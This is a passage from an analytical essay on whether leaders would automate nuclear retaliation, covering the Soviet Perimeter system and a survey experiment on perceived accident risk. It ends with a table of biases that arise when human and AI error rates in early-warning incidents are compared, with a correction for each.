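The experiment measures how the target of a threat might react, so it gives no direct evidence that a leader would take the risk. The Soviet precedent partly supports Singer, because the leadership rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves do not recommend automation.

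But a leader with this motive might not reject a machine even if it were proven to make more mistakes than people, because some risk of an accident is part of what makes the threat frightening. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 percentage points, but it had no significant effect among members of parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether such fears are justified when people can also make mistakes. A government could use a fair human baseline to judge whether automation is safer, but the comparison will only influence leaders who want to be safe.

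### Distortions and corrections

| Distortion | Side it flatters | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Treating nuclear war as nearly certain if one person had acted differently | The human rescuer, or critics of AI when AI began the incident | Estimate what each later check would have done |
| Letting one exceptional officer stand for all | People | Test ordinary crews on the same alarm |
| Quoting an AI error rate with no human rate beside it | People | Measure both on the same cases, with false alarms and missed attacks counted separately |
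| Demanding zero failures from AI alone | People | Apply the same limit to the existing chain |
| Counting slow responses but not false alarms | Machines | Count both kinds of error |
| Counting human errors but not human recoveries | Machines | Subtract the alarms that people stopped |
| Comparing real people with an ideal machine | Machines | Test an actual system with missing and misleading data |
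| Using the mistakes of people without AI as proof that AI advice does harm | Critics of AI | Compare similar people with and without the advice |
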